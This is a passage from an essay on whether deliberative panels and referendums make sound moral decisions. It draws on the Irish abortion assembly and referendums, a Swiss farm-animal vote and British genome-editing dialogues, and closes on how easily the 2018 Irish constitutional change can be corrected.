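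That answers only part of the objection. If a panel member casts the deciding vote against prawns and is wrong, the prawns bear the consequences. Having more influence gives her a reason to be careful only if she already cares about getting the answer right. Abortion is a partial exception, because many voters had been pregnant or might be one day and so had a personal stake in the policy. But that stake gave them no particular reason to judge the fetus's moral status correctly.

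Support in the Irish assembly ranged from 64 to 99 per cent depending on the ground for abortion, and supporters of unrestricted abortion divided almost evenly between a 12-week and a 22-week limit. If members had simply voted with one of two camps, support would have been much the same for every ground. These results don't fit the opinion piece's further prediction that when the facts are unclear, politics almost always turns honest uncertainty entirely into a contest of reputations. Mass voters may make equally fine distinctions, but a yes-or-no vote can't record them.

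The Swiss results are harder to interpret. If a vote has no consequences for the person casting it, she is also free to be generous, because her own yes won't make meat more expensive. Most people voted no anyway. This doesn't refute the objection that voters will be careless, because careless voters could favour either side.

The best evidence for the objection comes from the genome-editing dialogues. In 2022 participants admitted to protecting a "wilful ignorance" about how farmers produced their food. Being wrong cost them nothing, and being right would have cost them something, since a shopper who learns how a cheap chicken lived must either pay more or feel worse. The dialogue seems to have helped with this, because many participants wanted to learn more and resolved to choose their food more thoughtfully. (The organisers' report doesn't follow them to the supermarket.)

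Many participants also thought that the job shouldn't fall to shoppers, and felt entitled to expect public authorities to regulate farming according to the public's values. That is reasonable for people who know they avoid thinking about farming when they shop. Yet Swiss voters rejected such a rule less than three months after the last workshop. The results may differ because the participants deliberated rather than voted, because they were in Britain rather than Switzerland, or because they were considering better farming in general rather than a particular law with costs attached.

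### Were the decisions right?

None of these cases lets us tell those explanations apart. Only Ireland put related questions to both a panel and the electorate, and it worded them differently. No case had a comparison group that answered the same questions without attending the meetings. The people who took part may also have been unusual, since they had to be willing to spend five weekends discussing abortion.

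There is also no independent way to check whether any of the decisions was right. In 1983, 67 per cent of Irish voters supported adding a clause to the constitution that gave the unborn an equal right to life, and in 2018, 66 per cent voted to remove it. If there is one right answer to whether the clause belonged there, and that answer didn't change between the votes, one of the two majorities was wrong. We can't tell which from the size of the majorities or the turnout. The assembly's work is a reason to think the later decision was better informed, but someone who believes a fetus has full moral status will reply that well-informed people can still do a terrible wrong.

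Mistakes are easier to correct under the 2018 clause than under the 1983 one. Only another referendum could change the 1983 wording, and the one that replaced it came 35 years later. The 2018 wording leaves abortion to ordinary law, so parliament can revise the time limit or the permitted grounds when the evidence or public opinion changes.
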